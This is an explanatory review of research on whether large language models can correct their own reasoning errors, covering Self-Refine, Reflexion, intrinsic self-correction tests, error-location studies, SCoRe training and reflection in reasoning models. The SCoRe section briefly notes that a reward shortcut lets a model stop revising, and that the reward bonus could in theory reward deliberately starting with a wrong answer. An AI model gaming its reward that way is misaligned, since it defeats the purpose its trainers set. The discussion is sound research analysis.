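# Can large language models reduce reasoning hallucinations by correcting themselves?

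## The 2023 question and the first self-correction methods

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Some of this text reads well but is false or unsupported by any information available to the model. Researchers call such output hallucination. One proposed remedy is self-correction, in which the model reviews and revises its own answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works for reasoning, where an answer depends on a series of steps.

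In November 2023, Lei Huang, Weijiang Yu and colleagues asked whether self-correction can reduce hallucinations in reasoning, one of three open questions about hallucination in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. By hallucinations in reasoning they meant steps that are inconsistent with one another and conclusions that do not follow from the steps. They had little doubt that feedback from outside the model reduces these faults, whether it comes from retrieved documents, debate with other language models or a separate evaluation metric.

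The survey team left open whether a model can correct itself without such help. Papers on methods such as Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own drafts, had reported promising results, especially over several rounds of revision. Three other papers from the same year found that models still struggled to repair their own reasoning, including *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois. (Jie Huang and Lei Huang are different people.) Because the evidence conflicted, the survey team called for further work.

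In the version of the survey that *ACM Transactions on Information Systems* accepted in 2024, Lei Huang and colleagues dropped the self-correction question from the closing discussion without putting an answer in its place. They kept only two topics there, hallucination in models that process images and how well models recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

### What counts as a reasoning hallucination

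In their survey, Lei Huang and colleagues sort hallucinations into two groups. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or makes a claim that nobody can verify. In one of their examples, a model names Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the text the user supplied, or what the model has already written. This second group includes logical contradictions. In the survey's example, a model solving 2x + 3 = 11 correctly gets 2x = 8, then divides by 2 and wrongly concludes that x = 3.

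Some later definitions are narrower. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, defines hallucination as fluent text that is factually inaccurate or lacks support in external evidence. This definition doesn't cover whether the text is supported by the model's own earlier steps. The broader definition is more useful for reasoning. It defines a hallucination as output that is plausible but false, or that lacks support in the input, the evidence or the model's own earlier steps. A model's chain of thought is the set of intermediate steps it writes before its answer, and a reasoning hallucination is a hallucination within that chain.

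A small problem shows the two forms it can take. Mina buys 2 coffees a day at $3 each. How much does she spend in April? April has 30 days, so the right answer is 30 × 2 × $3 = $180.

Suppose a model writes that April has 31 days, so Mina buys 62 coffees and spends $186. The later steps are sound, but the first is an unsupported premise, a claim that the reasoning starts from or brings in without adequate evidence. Now suppose the model correctly starts from 30 days and works out that Mina buys 60 coffees, but then writes that 60 coffees at $3 each cost $63. It has added instead of multiplying. This is an invalid inference, a step that does not follow from the steps before it, even if those are true.

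Correcting the $63 takes nothing that is not already on the page, since anyone who redoes the multiplication will find the mistake. The 31 days are harder to catch by rereading, because nothing in the problem or the working contradicts them. Somebody has to know how long April is, or look it up. A model may well recall the right number on a second try, because the fact is common in its training data. With an obscure fact it may have nothing better to recall. (A premise that the model simply invents, say that Mina skips weekends, is an easier case, because a comparison with the question exposes it.)

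Researchers classify correction methods by where the missing information comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, a term from Jie Huang and colleagues, a model reviews and revises its own answer without outside information. External feedback is information that guides the revision and comes from a tool, a retrieved document, a test, a person or another model. A calendar would be external feedback on Mina's coffees, but an instruction to check the answer again would not, because it adds no information about April or multiplication.

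An oracle label is a correct answer used to tell the model whether to revise, a form of external feedback that is easy to miss. Researchers who run an experiment usually have the correct answers, so they can give the model this feedback. Someone with a real question can't, because they don't already know the answer.

### Self-Refine

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) introduces a loop in which one model performs every step, with no extra training. The method uses three prompts, each containing a few worked examples.

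1. The model receives the task x and writes a first output, y₀.
2. The same model receives the task and its latest output, yₜ, and writes feedback, fbₜ. The examples in the prompt push it towards feedback that names a particular passage and proposes a concrete change.
3. The model receives the task, all its earlier outputs and all the feedback on them, and writes a new output, yₜ₊₁.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the experiments.

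In one of the paper's examples, the task is to add the numbers from 1 to N. The first program uses a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, and the revised program uses the formula.

Madaan and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same models' first outputs. The largest gains were on writing tasks. GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6 for dialogue responses, and from 15 to 45 for sentences that had to include up to 30 given concepts. Most of the improvement came in the early rounds. The content of the feedback also mattered. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback.

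Those improvements are real, but four of the seven tasks relied on human or GPT-4 judgements of quality, and a reply can be more engaging without being better reasoned. The task closest to the survey's question was a set of 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, while ChatGPT rose from 74.8% to 75.0% and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%, gains of two or three problems each.

According to the paper, this happened because the models could not tell whether a solution contained an error. One wrong operation can go unnoticed in a chain of steps that looks consistent. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if all its other feedback was on wrong answers, it missed about three quarters of the errors.

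Two other results in the paper also indicate that the models' main weakness was in diagnosing their mistakes. When Madaan and colleagues used oracle labels, so that the models revised only wrong answers, scores rose to 68.9% for GPT-3.5, 76.2% for ChatGPT and 93.8% for GPT-4. The models could repair some of their mistakes once something else had found them. The team also read 35 failed revisions from mathematics and code optimisation by hand. In 33% the feedback had put the error in the wrong place, in 61% it had proposed an unsuitable fix, and in only 6% had the model revised badly after good feedback.

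Judging by its mathematics scores, Self-Refine fits better with the doubtful results than with the hopeful ones, where Lei Huang and colleagues placed it. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) still includes the method among techniques that use extra computation on an answer after training.

### Reflexion

Self-Refine revises a draft. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), published in the same month, starts the task again with notes on what went wrong. The method uses a memory and three components, all of which can be language models.

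The actor attempts the task, and everything it writes and does is recorded. The evaluator scores the attempt, often only as pass or fail. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads the record and the score, then writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The note is added to a memory that holds one to three notes, and the actor tries again with these notes in its input. The cycle ends when an attempt passes or the actor reaches the limit on attempts. The model's parameters never change, so anything it learns is stored only in the notes.

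One published example comes from a text game set in a house, where the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. On the first attempt, it finds a mug but looks for a lamp in the wrong place and fails. Its reflection records that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, picks up the mug, switches on the lamp and completes the task.

This design depends on the evaluator, which determines when to revise and when to stop. Shinn and colleagues used a different evaluator for each kind of task.

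| Task | Source of the evaluator's signal | Reported result | Intrinsic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: 100 questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles | Exact match with the answer key | GPT-4 rose from 39% to 51% when it searched for the articles, and from 68% to 80% when it received the right passages | No. The signal is an oracle label |
| ALFWorld: 134 household tasks in a text game | The game's responses, plus either a hand-written rule that flags repeated actions and overlong attempts, or a language model's verdict | 130 of 134 tasks solved with the rule, after repeated trials | No. The game supplies new information |
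| Programming: HumanEval, MBPP and hard Leetcode problems | Execution of tests that the model wrote | GPT-4 rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval in Python, and fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP in Python | No, though the model chose what to test |

HotpotQA is the closest of these tasks to plain reasoning, and it gives the agent the most helpful feedback. After each attempt, the agent learned whether its answer was correct, but it never saw the correct answer. It stopped as soon as it was right, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Written reflection still helped. Agents that simply retried their failed questions solved none of them, and agents that wrote reflections scored 8 points higher than agents that saw only their previous attempt. These results support the limited claim that a model can sometimes work out why it failed when it knows that it has failed.

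In programming, the feedback came partly from the model and partly from running code. The model wrote up to six tests for each problem, so it could repeat a misunderstanding of the problem in the tests, but running them still gave it new information. How much this helped depended on the tests. Among programs that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval in Python and 16.3% were wrong on MBPP. Shinn and colleagues blame the false passes on MBPP for the drop in accuracy there.

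They also ran one intrinsic condition. On 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without Reflexion and 68% with it. When the team removed the tests and left the model to reflect on its code unaided, the score fell to 52%. With tests but no written reflection, it stayed at 60%. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four problems, so its size means little. The team's explanation was that without tests, the model could not tell whether its program was already correct, so it kept editing, and some of the edits made the program worse.

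Reflexion did not help everywhere. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent showed no sign of improvement after four trials, and the researchers stopped the run. StarChat, a weaker open model, solved 26% of HumanEval problems both with and without Reflexion. Developers still use the design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent with the same evaluator and written reflections, and a memory that holds at most three reflections.

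### Why not give the right answer at first?

Jie Huang and colleagues began by asking why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer in the first place. In intrinsic self-correction, the model and the problem stay the same between the two attempts, and the model receives no new information. The researchers traced much of the early success to oracle labels and weak first prompts.

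Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. Most people need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. If reasoning problems are like this for language models, a model that fails to find the right answer could still recognise a wrong one, and having it check its own answer would be worthwhile. Madaan and colleagues made a similar claim, that a model whose first output falls short can often still give useful feedback on it.

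This is still a hypothesis about language models in general, and there are reasons to doubt it. In intrinsic self-correction, the model checks its own work, so whatever led it to write a wrong step may also lead it to approve that step. ChatGPT's record on grade-school mathematics seems largely consistent with this. The advantage of checking should also depend on the type of error. It should be greater for invalid inferences, because redoing one multiplication is less work than planning a whole solution. It should be smaller for false premises checked from memory, because the model relies on the same memory that supplied them.

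Even if the hypothesis is true, self-correction may not improve accuracy. A model that reviews all its answers may change some right ones to wrong ones, so accuracy rises only if the review corrects more errors than it introduces.

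## Why unaided review lowered accuracy in the tests of 2023 and 2024

In October 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether models become more accurate when they review their own answers and nobody tells them which ones are wrong. They chose benchmarks on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. When the models had no outside help, their accuracy fell in almost every test.

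### The same review with and without the answer key

The model answers the question, reviews its answer, and then answers again based on the review. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the review prompt on two of the three benchmarks was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." Each round of review takes two extra calls, and the researchers ran up to two rounds.

The tests had two conditions. With oracle labels, the review stopped as soon as an answer was right. In the intrinsic condition, the model reviewed every answer and had to decide whether to keep it.

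The benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems on which Self-Refine had barely helped; CommonSenseQA, 1,221 questions about everyday life with five options each; and 100 HotpotQA questions, which the models answered from memory. GPT-3.5 was tested on the full sets. The other models were tested on random samples of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets to save money, so each question in those samples counts for half a percentage point of accuracy.

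| Model | Benchmark | First answer | With oracle labels | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
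| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | not tested | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | not tested | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0% | not tested | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | not tested | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Oracle labels can make even random guessing look like self-correction. When a label shows that the first answer to a five-option question is wrong, four options remain, and two random guesses without repeats will include the right one half the time. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with oracle labels.

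The fall to 38.1% on the same benchmark means that the unaided review changed at least 49% of GPT-3.5's right answers to wrong ones. Jie Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which are often related to the question. A prompt to find problems pushes the model to switch from its first choice to one of these plausible alternatives. In one example, the question was what a fencing thrust with a sharp sword would result in. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". On review, it reasoned that fencers use blunted swords in matches and switched to "competition", although the question had specified a sharp sword.

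Accuracy fell less on mathematics problems, which don't come with a list of wrong answers to choose from. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems over two rounds of review. When it changed an answer, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

In two of the published transcripts, GPT-3.5 made almost the same mistake, once in its first answer and once in its review. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. The bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first removed the absent quarter twice and got $18, and its review corrected this to $24. In the other problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day for 30 days, and yogurts cost $5 for 4. GPT-3.5 correctly found that this costs $2.50 a day, or $75 in all. Its review then wrongly multiplied the daily cost by 15, the number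 of packs, instead of by 30 days, and changed the answer to $37.50. This review was worded just as confidently as the one that corrected the gift bag answer.

Jie Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also suggested that a well-trained model with a good prompt already gives its best answer to that prompt on the first try. Asking the model to criticize its answer changes the text it is responding to, which can lead it to give a worse answer.

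### Unequal budgets and weak first prompts

Jie Huang and colleagues found three faults in earlier work, one of which was the use of oracle labels. Another was that researchers compared methods that call the model many times against a baseline of a single answer. A fairer baseline is self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and takes the most common.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" compares multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, with self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers. On GSM8K, a single GPT-3.5 answer scored 76.7%. Three copies debating for two rounds, which produces nine responses, scored 83.0%. Self-consistency scored 82.5% with three responses and 88.2% with nine. On these figures, most of the benefit of debate came from having several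 answers to choose from.

The remaining fault was a weak first prompt, as in CommonGen-Hard, the Self-Refine task in which a model is given up to 30 concepts to use. The first prompt didn't make clear that all the concepts had to appear, but in the feedback prompt the model was asked which were missing. When Jie Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage started at 81.8%, and self-correction lowered it to 75.1%.

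The main objection to the 2023 results is that review prompts can also be unfair. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argue in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) that telling a model to find problems hints that its answer is wrong. They repeated the tests with a neutral request to verify the answer and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. GPT-4-Turbo's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 94.5% to 89.5% with the old prompt and rose to 95% with the neutral one. With neutral prompts, four models gained an average of 0.6 to 1.1 points across six benchmarks.

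The objection explains a good part of the drop in accuracy. Self-correction is still not a strong method, since GPT-4-Turbo's gain on GSM8K was one question. Jie Huang and colleagues had also tried milder prompts, again at temperature zero, telling GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. Accuracy still fell, though with the mildest prompt GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K.

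Liu and colleagues found one much larger gain, averaging 11.7 points over three benchmarks, for the 14-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen 2.5. But its first answers were suspiciously poor. It scored 74.5% on GSM8K before review, well below the 3-billion-parameter version's 85.2%. Review may have been making up for a bad first prompt, as on CommonGen-Hard.

### How many mistakes a review has to fix

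Net accuracy shows only the combined effect of two opposite changes. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that become right after revision. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially right answers that become wrong. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) describes how the two rates combine.

Let p₀ be accuracy before revision and p₁ accuracy afterwards. Of the answers that were right, a share of 1 − γ stays right. Of those that were wrong, a share of c becomes right. So:

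p₁ = p₀(1 − γ) + (1 − p₀)c

Subtracting p₀ from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

The first term is what the review gains and the second is what it loses. Accuracy rises only if the first is larger, which means:

c > γ × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

A review raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is greater than the share of right answers it spoils multiplied by p₀ / (1 − p₀), where p₀ is the accuracy of the first answers. This is true of any set of questions marked before and after a revision. It doesn't explain why a model changed an answer, but it does show why good models have so much trouble here, since they have few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to spoil. The multiplier is 3 when the first answers are 75% accurate and 19 when they are 95% accurate. A review that spoils 5% of right answers therefore has to fix more than 15% of the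 wrong ones in the first case and more than 95% in the second.

Review has little room to raise accuracy when most of the first answers are already right. In GPT-4's first round of review on GSM8K, the number of right answers fell from 191 out of 200 to 183. The review must therefore have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and more if it fixed any of the nine that were wrong at the start. To make up for eight such losses, it would have had to fix eight of those nine.

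Reitich also gets an exact count of corrections from the oracle condition, where no right answer could be lost. The total rose from 191 to 195, so GPT-4 fixed four of its nine mistakes, or 44%. Even at that rate, an unaided review would have had to keep at least 187 of the 191 right answers to avoid lowering accuracy.

Corruption rates that low are not a given. In one of Reitich's own experiments, the small open model Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its programs that already passed their tests, with no outside help. It broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. At 75% accuracy, a review with that corruption rate would need to fix about 24% of mistakes. At 95% it would lose accuracy even if it fixed every one. (The rates belong to a particular task, prompt and model, so this is an illustration and no forecast for other tasks.)

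### Finding mistakes and fixing them

A review can fail because the model doesn't notice the mistake or because it can't repair it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested these two abilities separately.

One test used 2,186 chains of thought that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic and closing sequences of brackets. For four of these, at least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the bracket puzzles. A patient reader can see the mistakes. In one chain, for example, the model sorts four words alphabetically but leaves one out of the combined list.

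The models mostly failed to find mistakes in chains of reasoning. To get a chain right, a model had to identify the first wrong step or recognize that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9%, when it judged each step separately. GPT-3.5 never got above 15%, and PaLM 2, which had written the chains, reached 25%. When the models checked more thoroughly, by making more separate judgements about each chain, they more often reported mistakes in chains that had none.

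For the repair test, Tyen and colleagues used the human and automatic marks as oracle labels. They cut each faulty chain just before its first wrong step, then had PaLM 2 write a different step there and continue to a new answer. As a control, they cut chains at random places.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
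|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Bracket sequences | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Knowing the location of the mistake raised PaLM 2's correction rate on every task, to between 1.7 and 3.5 times the rate when it restarted at a random location. This supports the view that finding mistakes was the main obstacle. But "can correct them" somewhat overstates the result, since PaLM 2 left more than half of its wrong answers wrong on every task even when it restarted at the mistake.

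The corruption rate, or the share of right answers that revision spoils, also matters because some right answers rest on faulty chains and so were revised too. Tyen and colleagues calculate that revision on the shuffled-objects task would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. By Reitich's identity, gains equal losses at a starting accuracy of c / (c + γ), or about 87%. These corruption rates are rough, because most tasks had only 45 right answers to spoil.

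Tyen and colleagues also tested how accurately mistakes must be located for correction to help. They mixed true locations with false ones, and gains outweighed losses on most tasks once 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. GPT-4 was less accurate than that. A small model trained on the other puzzles found mistakes better than PaLM 2 did on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy was also well below that range.

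More recent models also benefit when something other than the model finds the mistake. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) ran algebra software alongside three open models as they solved 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems. When the software found a false equation, it interrupted the model with a note that the line was wrong, but did not give the correct one. Accuracy rose by 6.0 to 10.2 points among answers with a detectable error and did not change measurably among the rest. The software checks each equation in isolation, so it misses correct calculations that start from a mistaken premise.

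Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, seems at first to contradict all this. Li gathered the wrong answers that three models gave to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then asked the models to correct them with and without a hint about where the error was. The abstract reports that hints hurt all the models. The results table shows otherwise:

| Model | Wrong answers | Fixed without a hint | Fixed with a hint |
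|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |

DeepSeek-Chat did better with hints, but the difference was only three out of 30 errors, which could easily be chance. The other two did clearly worse. However, the hints came from the models themselves, which often misidentify where an error is, and a hint that points to a correct step may well be worse than none. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also old models by 2026. Li's results are a reason to avoid unreliable hints, but they do not contradict Tyen and colleagues' finding about true error locations.

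Li also concludes from the same table that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction. The table supports this only weakly, because DeepSeek-Chat's small sample makes its lower correction rate uncertain and the models classified their own errors. The idea is still plausible, since misreading a problem should be harder to catch than bad arithmetic. Li tested only wrong answers, so the study yields no corruption rate. GPT-3.5 called 82% of its wrong answers incorrect, but this is little evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones, since a model that rejected every answer would score 100%.

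### The conditions for success

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) critically surveyed the conflicting papers on self-correction. It checked whether each had started from the best first answer the model could give and whether it had used information that a real user would lack. Many papers had started from weaker answers or used such information. Self-Refine, for example, included examples with wrong labels in some of its prompts for first answers but not in its feedback prompts.

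Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no earlier work had convincingly shown a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks where checking is much easier than answering. A model that lists politicians born in New York, for instance, can check each name with a separate question. Self-correction also worked with reliable external feedback, such as the results of running a program, and after additional training on large amounts of data. SCoRe, a reinforcement-learning method from 2024, is one example of successful training. Like Tyen and colleagues, Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was producing feedback, because models could usually revise an answer when the feedback was good. They were judging what researchers had demonstrated by then, and did not claim that unaided correction is impossible.

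These studies tested unaided review almost entirely on chat models of 2023 and 2024, chiefly GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama-2 and PaLM 2. None of the tests described here covered unaided review in reasoning models, which are trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. A later benchmark, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), included reasoning models and found that self-correction methods gave them only marginal gains while taking more time.

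## Training models to correct themselves, and how often they then do

Developers can also train a model to review its answers, rather than only asking it to. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this with two of Google's Gemini models in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SCoRe, trains a model to attempt each problem twice. Between attempts, the model is told that its solution might contain an error. The wording is the same whether the first answer is right or wrong, so the second attempt is intrinsic self-correction.

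In one published example, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder of (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6). The trained model multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192, then wrongly stated that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. On its second attempt, it replaced 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

### Why examples of corrections were not enough

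The team first tried fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of the behaviour they wanted. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash attempt competition problems from the MATH collection twice each. One set of examples included only cases where the first answer was wrong and the second was right. Another paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problems. The team also tried adding cases where both answers were right, so that the model would learn not to change right answers.

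| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change (points) | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | −11.2 | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | −14.2 | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful revisions, plus right-to-right cases | 53.6% | 54.0% | +0.4 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Paired answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Paired answers, plus right-to-right cases | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
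| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all 500 test problems. Fine-tuning only on successful revisions made results worse, perhaps because every training example showed an answer that needed changing.

Kumar and colleagues blame two faults, distribution shift and collapse. Distribution shift means that the training examples differ from the model's later inputs. The examples contained the original model's mistakes, but fine-tuning changes which mistakes the model makes. As training on paired answers went on, the model got better at correcting the stored first attempts and worse at correcting its own new ones. Collapse means that the model stops revising. The version trained on paired answers and right-to-right cases did not change any answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

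Reinforcement learning deals with the distribution shift because the model trains on its own current attempts and is rewarded when they are right, but it did not prevent collapse. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by answering well the first time and then repeating that answer, so the training does not specifically reward learning to revise.

### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe makes that shortcut less rewarding.

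1. In Stage I, only the second attempt earns a reward. A strong penalty keeps the first attempts close to those of the original model, which leaves better revision as the main way to earn more.
2. In Stage II, both attempts earn rewards. Let r1 and r2 be the scores of the first and second attempts, each 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The second attempt earns r2 plus a bonus of α(r2 − r1), where α is a positive number, ideally above 1.

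The bonus is α when a wrong answer becomes right, −α when a right answer becomes wrong, and zero otherwise. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α in total, while two right answers earn 2, so if α is above 1, a model could in theory gain by starting with a wrong answer. In practice, first-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0%.

Stage I and the bonus both increased the gain between attempts. The gain was 4.4 points with both, 2.2 without Stage I, and 2.6 without the bonus.

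On MATH, SCoRe training mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. Revision lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points but raised the trained model's by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 1.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers and 14.4 from spoiling fewer right ones. The original model corrected 23 wrong answers and spoiled 79 right ones, while the trained model corrected 29 and spoiled 7. The correction rate c rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, and the corruption rate γ fell from 30.0% to 2.3%.

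The pattern was different for programming. On HumanEval, training raised the gain between attempts from 3.0 points to 12.2, and 7.3 of the extra 9.2 points came from correcting more wrong answers. Training can therefore help models fix wrong answers as well as avoid changing correct ones.

The 15.6 points overstate the practical benefit, since nobody has to use a revision that lowers accuracy. A fairer comparison is with a model the team trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which scored 61.8% on MATH. SCoRe's second attempt was 2.6 points better, with about twice the computation. Revision also helped more than taking extra independent samples. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote added 7.4 points when all the solutions were independent and 10.5 when half were revisions.

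Training needed an answer key for every problem to compute the rewards, but the finished model can be used without one. The team trained the model on only one round of revision, and they warn that further rounds may help less.

### Reasoning models

SCoRe separates answering from reviewing, but a reasoning model does both within one chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are early examples. In a typical training run, the model writes several chains for each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the answer key. Training then makes the chains that reached correct answers more likely. Developers also make reasoning models by fine-tuning ordinary models on chains written by a stronger reasoning model.

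Such a model can review its work without being told to. It often writes remarks such as "Wait" or "let me check" in its chain of thought, then re-examines an earlier step or answer. This is called reflection.

Reasoning models are much better than older chat models at finding mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave several reasoning models the puzzles Tyen and colleagues had used to test error-finding. GPT-4 located the first mistake in 17.1% to 62.3% of reasoning chains, depending on the puzzle, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 located it in 64.3% to 92.0%. But another model had written those chains, so the results don't show how well either model notices its own mistakes.

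### Errors in a model's own output

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether a model's ability to correct a mistake depends on who appears to have made it. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written reply. The easiest questions used errors such as 1 + 1 = 3, while harder sets used flawed solutions to mathematics problems.

The blind spot is the proportion by which a model's accuracy falls when an error is in its "own" reply instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 40% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 50%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The models often failed to correct an error in their own reply even though they had the knowledge to do so.

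Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added word.

Tsui attributes the difference to training data. People who write example answers for a model usually leave out false starts. In five common fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained none of the words, such as "Wait" or "Hmm", that often introduce a correction. In two large datasets of chains from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 such words. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, but the improvement carried over to mathematics problems. This is consistent with the model having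 learned a habit of checking more than new facts.

Planted errors are useful for isolating a cause, but they are a poor guide to how often models miss their own mistakes. Tsui also took errors that models had actually made and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so at least that share were errors they could have caught in their own work. It is unclear from this test whether the models lacked the knowledge to catch the rest or failed to use it.

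The result for "Wait" needs similar caution. Every planted item contains an error, so the word works rather like an oracle label marking which answers to revise. The accuracy figures don't show how many right answers it would turn into wrong ones.

### What happens after the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied reflection in unaltered reasoning chains. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of its marks in a sample. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

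More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens (words or word fragments) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a good review should confirm a right answer. The team also built a detector that stops the model Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, which cut tokens by 29.9% and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. If the detector stopped in the right places, 19.1% of first candidates were wrong, and letting the model continue repaired a net fifth of them. The equivalent figure for SCoRe on MATH is 11%, or 4.4 points out of the 40 that were wrong at first. The models and problems differ too much to rank the two results, but both show that reflection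 repairs some mistakes, though there are few to repair and it uses many tokens.

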